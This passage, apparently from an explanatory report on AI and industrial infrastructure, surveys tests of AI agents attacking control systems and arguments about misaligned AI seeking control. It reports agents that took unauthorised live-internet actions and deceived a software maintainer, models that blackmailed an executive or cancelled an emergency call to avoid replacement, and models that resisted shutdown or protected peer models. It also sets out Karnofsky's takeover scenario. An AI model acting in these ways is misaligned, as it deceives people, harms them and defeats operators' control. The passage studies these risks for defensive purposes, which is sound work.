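Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, and found organisations that did dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. Staff trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported small errors before they grew. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop flight operations.

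The two sides disagree partly about how to interpret a good safety record. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the history of US nuclear weapons, which included no accidental nuclear detonation. He found many near misses and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Critics also note that air traffic controllers deliberately keep aircraft far apart, which makes their system less tightly coupled than a reactor. The Berkeley research shows that good organisation can greatly reduce accidents, but it can't rule out a rare failure that the organisation has not yet experienced.

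Learned controllers could strengthen both of the properties that worried Perrow. Engineers can't easily trace why such a controller chose a command, and a controller rewarded for efficiency may run machines closer to their limits, leaving less slack. Learned controllers could also weaken the practices that the Berkeley researchers admired, for instance by causing the loss of manual skill that CISA warns about. But a company with a fleet of identical controllers can learn from one near miss and correct every copy within days, which no human workforce could do. Waymo attempted this with its update after the power cut. A faulty correction could also reach every car at once.

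## Can today's AI systems operate or attack industrial equipment on their own?

Today's AI systems can do parts of this. Narrow AI controllers run cooling plants without a person supervising each command, and in tests AI agents have broken into protected computer networks and moved real machinery. No public evidence shows an agent doing all of this unaided at a defended, working plant.

Running equipment well means keeping it efficient and within its limits for months. Attacking it instead requires the ability to find a way into the network that controls it and to identify which commands will produce a chosen physical effect. A system can have one of these three abilities without the others. For example, Luo and colleagues' controller runs a chiller plant but has no means of breaking into a network. An agent that gets into a plant's network may be unable to identify what the pumps are for.

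### Running equipment

Narrow learned controllers have the best record of operating industrial equipment on their own, based on the data centres and chiller plants described earlier. There is much less public evidence about general-purpose agents. Choi and colleagues' eGridGPT works on a simulated grid and leaves decisions to staff. The US Department of Energy has introduced the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which lets utilities and researchers attack an AI model meant for energy systems and measure how easily they can manipulate it or make it behave unsafely. That would help a utility choose the model that is harder to manipulate, but wouldn't establish that the model can run a grid well.

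Operating industrial equipment also requires far more reliability than attacking it. Suppose an agent runs a chiller plant by making a decision every five minutes, and 99.9% of its decisions are sound. It would make about 26 bad decisions over three months. Suppose another agent completes an attack in only 3 of every 10 attempts. If the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An agent could therefore become dangerous to a plant well before it is reliable enough to run one.

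### Getting into the network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures this ability with cyber ranges. These are simulated networks in which an agent has to complete a long chain of steps. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Another range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

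In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic. The model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but never completed Cooling Tower. It got stuck on the ordinary IT steps that came first, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* treats the failure as poor evidence that the model lacked industrial skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in the same way, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

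In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. It also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI capped the models at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) and thought a higher limit would probably improve their results.

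Cooling Tower is much easier to attack than a well-run plant. The agent starts with access to the network, which an outside attacker would have to gain first. The range has no staff looking for intruders and no defensive software, and AISI did not penalise agents for actions that would set off alarms. At a real plant, an alarm during one of the seven failed attempts might have led staff to disconnect the network before an eighth.

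AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, which copies the office network of a fictional research company and contains no industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the results, which AISI published in December. The range has automated protection on its computers, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

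AISI attached many caveats. It had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and a misconfigured router gave the agents an easier start than intended. Again, nobody was watching the network or responding to intrusions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But it thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

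This matters for industrial equipment because attackers often reach it through the office network, and the models tested on Cooling Tower that spring failed at the IT steps. The Astra models would probably get past many of those steps, but AISI has published no Cooling Tower results for models tested after May.

There is also evidence that models are worse at finding genuine software flaws than planted ones. The US consulting and defence company Booz Allen Hamilton tested models on both. They scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine of the leading models scored zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large piece of working software, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Zero Energy had no planted route either, so the limit may depend on the target, or the newest models may have overcome it.

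### Causing a physical effect

Booz Allen published the most direct test of physical effects in October 2026. It built an isolated copy of a factory's systems in a Virginia laboratory, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robot arm. The company told the AI models which parts of the network to examine but gave them no engineering documents. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model took control of the robot arm and moved it.

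A single SCADA gateway already had open connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified, so a model that controlled the gateway could command all of them. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* cautions that the model only inferred that it could also show operators false readings on their screens, and that no real operator was deceived.

The models did not act entirely on their own, because a person had to approve every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). Firewalls and barriers between parts of the network delayed or stopped some actions, and in one run a local setting on a motor prevented the model from starting it remotely. But the models often found another route. Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, chose the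 objectives and did not name the two models, so other researchers would need to repeat the test to show how widely its results apply.

Moving a robot arm is also a modest physical effect. Damaging a plant in a chosen way usually takes knowledge of the process, such as how a refrigeration system behaves when its valves are in the wrong positions. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky reviewed about 40 industrial attacks from the second quarter of 2026 and found that the few that reached machinery differed mainly in how well the attacker understood it. An agent that can read equipment manuals might supply some of that knowledge.

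The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested something closer to this in the summer of 2025, to improve defences. Its researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, to reproduce attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The laboratory estimates that the work took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. The attack involved more than 100 steps, according to PNNL (2026). The researchers had built many of the necessary tools in advance, so the result mostly measures how much faster an expert team can work with AI. However, when one of those tools failed, Claude found another way to do the same job.

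In October 2026, the cybersecurity company Frenos reported more alarming results from testing ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems such as water treatment and power distribution. Three of the six leading commercial models produced working plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, and the other three did so in 17.9% to 31.9%, according to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best non-American one reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%.

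These figures come from a vendor and measure only how well the models planned attacks. Frenos gave each model a description of the target, some initial access, a list of possible actions and a goal. The model had to put the steps in order, and the researchers checked in a simulation whether the plan would reach the goal. Real attackers have to discover most of that information. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, Frenos acknowledged that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. It also acknowledged that the study did not show they could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. Because Frenos did not name the models, outsiders can't tell why three leading models did so much worse than the other three.

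Even a failed attack might interrupt a service, because industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, according to Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026). An agent that doesn't understand a plant is unlikely to cause the effect its user wants, but it might stop the pumps by accident.

### The Monterrey water utility

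In January 2026 an unidentified attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area of Mexico. The utility was one of several Mexican public bodies the attacker compromised between December 2025 and February 2026 with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The security company Gambit recovered material from the campaign and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, to examine the attack on the utility.

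Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, most of them malicious programs that AI had written. Claude did most of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line program that it kept revising as parts of it succeeded or failed. GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish.

The attacker asked Claude to explore the office network and, as far as Dragos could tell, had no prior interest in industrial equipment. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the utility's industrial systems. Without being told to look for such systems, it identified the server as a valuable target, studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried to log in. Every attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT network.

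Claude's contribution was to notice the gateway, a server that an attacker who knew little about water systems might have passed over. Dragos says Claude recognised its importance within hours of getting into the office network. But the methods Claude used were already public, and a login it could not guess stopped it. Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new industrial abilities, and said it had not seen AI independently disrupt infrastructure in real attacks. It published this in May, before the tests of the Astra models. Dragos sells the industrial network monitoring that it recommends to plants, but its finding that the attack failed does little to help those sales.

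Across the laboratory tests and this case, people do more of the work or the AI achieves less as the target becomes more realistic.

| Case | Target | What people did | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | Simulated industrial network with no defenders | Gave the agent access to the network | Completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Frenos | Simulated industrial systems | Supplied the target, access and possible actions | Workable plans |
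| Booz Allen | Real equipment in an isolated laboratory | Approved each exploit and physical action | Moved a robot arm |
| Monterrey | A working water utility | Directed the intrusion | Failed to log in to an industrial gateway |

The comparison doesn't fully reflect the newer models, because the Monterrey attacker finished before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By mid-October 2026, later attacks had disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody had publicly attributed any of them to AI, according to Help Net Security.

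### Agents that went beyond their tests

A person directed the Monterrey attack, but in several other cases in 2026, agents reached real systems that nobody had authorised them to touch. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a computer that was running a cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run the test 122 times with seven models, and agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

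In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used them. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting real-world harm.

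OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report found that the company's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The targets in all these accounts were people, software and computer networks, and none of the accounts describes an agent operating physical equipment.

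People who see these incidents as a warning point out that the agents deceived strangers and crossed boundaries without anyone telling them to. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". OpenAI says the instructions for AISI's test identified the networks the agents could attack and named several off-limits systems, so the agents had at least some guidance about where to stop.

The opposing view is that the agents were doing their assigned task in badly secured tests. AISI had told them to break into computers, switched off filters that normally block such behaviour, and left them connected to the internet without live monitoring. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. AISI also can't say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reached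 a compatible conclusion about the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, finding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them.

The test conditions explain much of the behaviour but not all of it, since AISI found that some agents went out of bounds even when they had the information they needed to solve the task properly. The incidents can be explained without assuming that the agents had lasting aims of their own. An agent that breaks into a neighbouring system to finish its work could cause a plant owner the same damage as one with a hidden motive.

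That owner can't judge from the incidents how likely this is. AISI chose hard hacking tasks to find the limits of what the models could do, and a maintenance assistant would not normally be given such a task or run on a model with its filters removed. But it might well have an open internet connection, a job it could not complete within its permissions, and nobody monitoring it.

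## Why might a misaligned AI seek control of infrastructure?

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Some AI safety researchers argue that such a system might seek control of power stations, data centres and factories whatever its goals were, because these would help with almost any goal. The argument has three premises:

1. Staying in operation and gaining resources help with a wide range of goals.
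2. Infrastructure supplies both.
3. A capable misaligned system would act on this, even if people tried to stop it.

The argument depends most on the third premise. The first two show only that control of infrastructure would be useful, and an agent may pass up something useful because it is too risky or conflicts with another goal.

### Testing the premises

The first premise applies what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the idea that some means serve so many ends that agents with very different goals would all have a use for them. A system told to prove theorems and a system told to sell shoes would both fail if someone switched them off too early. The premise is hard to dispute for a system that makes long-term plans and can take its own shutdown into account. It doesn't apply to Luo and colleagues' chiller controller, which predicts only how its settings will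 affect the plant. It also matters little for short tasks, since an agent booking a pump repair gains nothing from a second data centre.

AI systems run on computers, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts, but a system can use infrastructure without controlling it. Companies buy electricity for their data centres, and an AI system with money could do the same. Control helps only if the supplier might cut the system off or sell the power to someone else, so this reason to seek control is strongest when the system is already in conflict with people or expects to be.

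Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds two gaps in the argument for the third premise. First, an agent may have many goals. Staying in operation could help with one and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes, so we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing its goals and how it weighs them. Second, the argument has to cover cases in which the agent's actions would cause a catastrophe, which would frustrate many goals. Assuming that the agent places no value on human welfare could fill both gaps, but that is a strong assumption that needs its own evidence.

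The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a formal result about shutdown, which Thorstad also examines. A simplified version with numbers shows how it works. Suppose people will press an agent's shutdown button with probability *g*, but the agent can interfere and lower this to *f*. It expects to achieve *U* if it keeps running and *P* if it stops. By interfering, it gains:

(g − f) × (U − P)

The gain is positive whenever *U* is larger than *P*, so an agent that cares only about what it achieves will interfere. Thornley's proof assumes that the agent has no objection to tampering with the button in itself. Thorstad questions this kind of assumption with the example of his dog, which picks up disgusting things on walks but drops them when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running if nobody objects and to stop if somebody does.

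The formula also shows how strong such an aversion to tampering would have to be. If *g* is 0.5, *f* is 0.1, *U* is 10 and *P* is 2, the agent gains 3.2 by interfering, and an aversion worth 5 would be enough to stop it. If *U* rises to 20, the gain is 7.2 and the same aversion is too weak. A system that could achieve far more by controlling a power grid would therefore need a much stronger aversion, or one that no gain could outweigh.

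Training can give a system goals that nobody intended, through the goal misgeneralisation described earlier. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin but kept going to the coin's old location after researchers moved it. But a goal like that gives an agent no reason to take over a power station. The third premise requires a system whose unintended goals are also long-term and hard to satisfy, and which does not care enough about people's objections to hold back.

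### Threat, weapon and supply

A misaligned AI that controlled infrastructure could use that control to deter people from shutting it down, to harm them, or to supply itself with power, chips and repairs.

Deterrence would mean threatening to damage a grid or a water supply unless people left the AI running. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a blog post by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, compares this to the position of many small countries, which have enough destructive power and enough allies that stronger countries hesitate to attack. But a threat works only if people know about it, so the AI would have to reveal itself, and operators could then start disconnecting equipment. Operators would also have to believe that the AI would hold off if they complied.

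A misaligned AI that wanted to weaken its opponents could disable equipment they depended on without warning, perhaps during an attack by other means. The speed of the Iberian blackout suggests that a few minutes of access would be enough. The AI would not need to know how to run the grid well.

Supply is much more demanding, because the system would have to keep power stations, chip factories and repair crews working for years. It could do this by controlling the machines, by paying people or by deceiving them. The next section discusses whether it could ever manage without people.

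These uses conflict with one another, because an AI system that wrecked the grid would also cut the power to its own data centres. Backup batteries and generators would keep them running for a while, but the generators would need fuel deliveries and the computers would eventually need spare parts. This makes a threat to black out the whole grid less credible.

The conflict is weaker if the system can be selective. Most of Europe kept its power when Spain and Portugal lost theirs, so a system running on servers in one region could black out another. It could also attack something it needs less than people do, such as drinking water, or first obtain servers with their own power supply. But each of these options takes more preparation and more precise control than causing a large blackout, so people would have more chances to notice.

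### Seizing control

One way AI systems could gain control is by taking access that nobody meant to give them. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that developers have built AI systems with roughly human skills in research and planning, and that these systems work together to overthrow humanity. He considers whether they could succeed, but does not try to show that they would want to.

He thinks AI systems would have a good chance because there could be so many of them. In his example, training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computers used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year. That number of copies is equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers.

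Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AI systems by unplugging their servers, but he expects the systems to behave well until they have somewhere safe to operate. They might persuade or threaten people into renting servers and buying property for them. They might also exploit flaws in a company's computers to make it look as though they were doing their jobs. Karnofsky calls the resulting base a "headquarters", where the systems could run servers and factories and build robots or weapons.

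Connected equipment would help the AI systems at two points. By then, they might already be driving cars and operating robots or military drones as part of their work. From the headquarters, they could also break into computer systems elsewhere until they could disable or control most other people's equipment. People could shut down any AI system they caught helping, but they would then struggle to use the machines it had been running. Karnofsky describes the details as speculative and doesn't rely on any particular one.

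The main weakness of Karnofsky's argument is its starting assumptions. If the third premise is false, the number of copies doesn't matter. The copies must also act together, including those made by rival companies and those that people are using for protection. Karnofsky answers the objection that competing AI systems would keep each other in check by saying that only the total resources of AI and of humanity matter. That follows if the systems share goals that conflict with ours and are willing to cooperate, but not if some of them would report the plan.

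There is a little evidence that AI models protect one another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had previously worked together on good terms. Because the test involved disabling only one switch, it is weak evidence that millions of copies would keep a secret for months.

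### Handing control over

People might also give control away without any AI system trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. Companies build what households need because households have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, households would have less wage income, and companies would have less reason to meet their needs.

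Competition would drive the shift towards AI. A company that insisted on close human supervision would be slower and more expensive than rivals that didn't, and could eventually go out of business. Expecting this, companies and workers would invest less in human skills, which would make the next step towards AI easier to justify.

Suppose an electricity company lets AI forecast demand, then operate the network, and later decide which lines to repair. Each step saves money and works well. After 20 years the company has no engineers who could run the network by hand, and its best customers are AI data centres that can outbid households for power. The company spends its repair budget on the lines that serve them, so households have more power cuts, although no AI system has broken a rule or sought power.

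Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay wealthy but lose influence over what the economy produces. In a more severe outcome, competition from AI makes land, energy and raw materials too expensive for many people, and markets stop maintaining the infrastructure those people need to survive. This route does not depend on the third premise, so Thorstad's criticisms of that premise do not weaken it.

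The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier described both a gradual and a sudden failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part, machine learning makes society better at achieving whatever it can measure, which leads to a slow catastrophe. For example, a water company might meet every target for reported leaks while the pipes that nobody inspects deteriorate. In the second part, training produces "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, and these could come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns. The second part does need something like the third premise, although the power-seeking comes from training rather than from a deliberate plan.

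Critics of these accounts ask why people couldn't take control back. Lost skills and dependence on machines would make this slow and expensive, but a country could retrain engineers and rebuild manual controls. On this view, the loss becomes permanent only if AI systems resist, so the argument still depends on the third premise. Critics also say the gradual story leaves out force. If AI systems ran most of the world's weapons by then, people might be unable to take control back for the same reason as in Karnofsky's story.

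Kulveit and colleagues answer that economic, political and cultural losses would reinforce one another. Companies that profited from AI could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and a government that relied on taxes from AI would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This explains why taking back control could be politically difficult, but not why it would be impossible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that these accounts also assume that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. Grid operators' current caution suggests that the handover would be slow, at least in electricity, but that caution could disappear if a few companies saved a lot of money by abandoning it.

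### Models that resist replacement

Researchers have tested the third premise by giving AI models a chance to prevent their own shutdown or replacement. The best-known test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several companies. Each model played an assistant called Alex, which could read a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. It then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle would replace it that day with a model that had different goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

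Most models tried to blackmail Kyle in at least some of the 100 runs each received. Many still did so when the researchers removed the goal conflict and left only the threat of replacement. When the researchers removed the threat as well, no model blackmailed anyone.

Another version gave the model control of a building's emergency alerts. Kyle was trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen would kill him, and the system had called for help. The model could cancel the call, but its instructions permitted this only for false alarms and warned that cancelling could endanger people. The researchers reported results for ten models, leaving out any that cancelled the call in more than 1% of runs even when they had no conflict with Kyle. Results for six of them appear below.

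| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail, with replacement only | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | About 0% |

The obvious criticism is that the researchers forced the result. Anthropic's team repeatedly adjusted the blackmail scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The emails implied that colleagues had failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody else could overrule him in time, so blackmail seemed to be the model's only way to avoid replacement. Anthropic itself calls the server-room case "extremely contrived".

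The team answers that it wanted to find out whether models had limits they would never cross. Leaving only one harmful option also made the models easier to compare. The team says that models generally preferred ethical options when they had any, and that it knew of no similar behaviour in real use. In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it called the situation real and 6.5% of those where it called it a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only acting out a story, although a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

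Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 37% of tests, down from 96%, when explicitly told not to endanger people or exploit private affairs. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write that newer models do better on the original test, where Anthropic has reported substantial progress. They found other kinds of misbehaviour in newer models, but warn that they deliberately searched for failures, so their rates do not predict how often these would happen in ordinary use. They also describe a real case in which an AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into accepting it.

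### The robot dog

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* extended this kind of test to a physical machine. Palisade, which studies the risks of AI, connected a language model to a robot dog and told the model to patrol a room. The model could see through the dog's camera and control its movement. Pressing a large red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would switch the robot off at its next action.

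When the model saw someone press the button, it sometimes took steps to prevent the shutdown, such as changing the program that carried it out. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not end it. The model could interfere only because the shutdown depended on software it could edit. If the button had cut the battery's connection to the motors instead, there would have been no program for the model to change.

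In Palisade's earlier experiments on computers, how often models resisted shutdown depended on the wording of their instructions. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, prevented the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

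Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, rather than trying to preserve themselves. When they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared, as Thorstad reports. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, some models resorted to blackmail after learning of a similar plan to replace them. Palisade, quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, replied that clearer instructions often reduce resistance without eliminating it, and that models in real use will often receive conflicting instructions.

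DeepMind researchers have also found that scheming and sabotage almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal, and that businesses rarely write prompts that do. But Dawn Song, who worked on the study of models protecting one another, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such emphasis. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) adds that resistance has appeared in models from several companies, so a single odd model can't explain it. The rates differ so much between models, however, that training probably has a large effect.

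These models used access they already had, mostly to protect a task or position the researchers had given them, and none tried to gain control of new equipment. The experiments therefore support a limited form of the third premise, in which a model sometimes keeps control when it should give it up. Even this limited form matters to a plant owner, because a controller that blocks its own shutdown could keep running a pump that operators are trying to stop. There is much less support for the stronger form, in which a system seeks out power stations and factories because they would be useful later.

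### Where people connect it

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or must make extreme sacrifices to do so. In their view, this requires a system that tends to undermine control, is capable enough to do so, and has been given the opportunity by where people deployed it.

They divide that opportunity into three parts. *Criticality* is the importance of whatever the AI system interacts with, and their examples include energy grids. The other two, *access* and *permissions*, roughly match what earlier sections called reach and authority. The same model would therefore be more dangerous in a grid control room than answering customers' questions, even if its goals were identical.

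In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. In particular, agents could not yet carry out complex plans over long periods. This account of agents' abilities is already somewhat dated, because it came before the incidents that summer in which agents broke into real computer systems. Bengio and colleagues also report that experts disagree widely. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

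Owners can decide on access and permissions without settling that disagreement, but they face the same commercial pressure that drives the gradual route. An operator that keeps an AI system out of its control room gives up some of the savings, but connecting the system early may mean relying on safeguards that nobody has tested against a system trying to get around them.

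## What would stop an AI system from taking such control?

Physical equipment is hard to take over on a large scale. Installations differ, some machinery has no network connection, many protections work without software, and staff can intervene on site. An AI system that overcame these obstacles would still need people or machines to deliver fuel and make repairs. All this makes it very hard to keep control of many installations for months or years. It does less to prevent brief, scattered damage, which may take only a few hours of access to poorly secured equipment.

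### The attack on Polish power and heat plants

A cyberattack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 tested most of these obstacles. The attackers were people, as far as anyone has reported. An official attribution in July 2026 named Russia's Federal Security Service, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. The table below draws on the *Energy Sector Incident Report* and the *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, both published in 2026 by CERT Polska, Poland's national team for handling computer security incidents.

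| Target | What the attackers did | What kept working |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Cut the farms' links to the local grid operators, who lost remote control | Electricity generation |
| Heat and power plant with almost 500,000 heat customers | Stole data and tried to wipe the computers, but security software blocked the attempt | Heat supply |
| Heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents | Stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system | Heat and electricity supplies to customers |

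Official accounts differed on how serious the attacks were. A senior minister said at the time that they had come "very close" to blacking out almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska found that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilised the national grid. The minister's figure matches the number of heat customers at the large plant, so the remark may have been about heating. Losing heat during a freezing week would have been dangerous even with a stable grid.

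### What protects each site

A command that stops a pump at one plant may do nothing at another. Luo and colleagues had to adapt their cooling controller to each building even with the owners' help, and an intruder would have to work out the differences alone. In the Polish attack, the intruders failed to connect to some of the motor drives at the smaller heat plant, probably because they had not studied them fully, according to CERT Polska.

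But breaking equipment takes much less knowledge of a site than running it. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers disabled controllers from two manufacturers and had automated at least part of the work. CERT Polska says the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords across facilities, so one stolen login may give access to several, even if their equipment differs. Some operators' computers had a different administrator login, and the attackers failed to get into those or damage them.

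Some businesses also use similar equipment at hundreds of sites. On the night of 11–12 October 2026, hackers took over internet-connected refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets and heated some units to as much as 122°F (50°C). Food spoiled, machines broke and some stores reported fires, according to Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*. The article found no confirmed evidence that AI was involved. The stores belonged to several competing chains, so separate ownership did not protect them.

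Old and disconnected machinery is a stronger obstacle, because no network command can turn a valve that only moves by hand. But it is hard to know which machinery is really disconnected. A controller at the smaller Polish heat plant was not exposed to the internet, yet the attackers reached it from a wind farm. Both sites used a private mobile data network run by the local grid operator, and a configuration error let any device on that network contact any other. CERT Polska found that this error was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. Old equipment that is connected may be easier to attack than new equipment, because its makers may no longer fix its software flaws.

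Some protections need no software. A fuse melts when the current is too high, and a relief valve opens when the pressure is too high, whatever commands the controller sends. These devices can prevent an explosion or a ruined transformer, but often by stopping the service, which may be what the attacker wanted. Many newer protective devices are programmable, and in two cases in Poland, attackers disabled digital protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. The automatic load shedding that limited the damage in Huang and colleagues' simulations also depends on relays.

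Staff on site did most to limit the harm at the smaller heat plant. They began restoring the system at about 7:30 a.m., roughly half an hour after the attack took effect, by resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The intruders stayed on the network until after 10, but no customer lost heat. The staff did not know they were under attack and assumed that a contractor doing maintenance that week had made a mistake.

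This defence works best when few sites fail at once. The substations that connect wind and solar farms to the grid usually have no staff, so someone has to drive out to repair them. If a company has five crews that can each restore two substations a day, it needs three days to restore 30 substations and a month to restore 300.

### Attacking hundreds of targets at once

Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, compares the feared effects of cyberattacks with those of hurricanes and argues that causing a nationwide blackout with a cyberattack would be extremely difficult. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Matthew van der Merwe (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about difficulty. He estimates that to cause $100 billion in economic damage, an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly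 a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

A hundred million people without power for seven days makes 700 million person-days, so the estimate implies damage of about $140 per person per day. The real figure would depend on how much work people could postpone rather than lose. The Iberian blackout came to at most about 33 million person-days, or about 5% of the GovAI scenario, if all 50 million people were without power for the full 16 hours. The Iberian grid collapsed within minutes, but operators could start restoring it immediately because nobody was trying to stop them.

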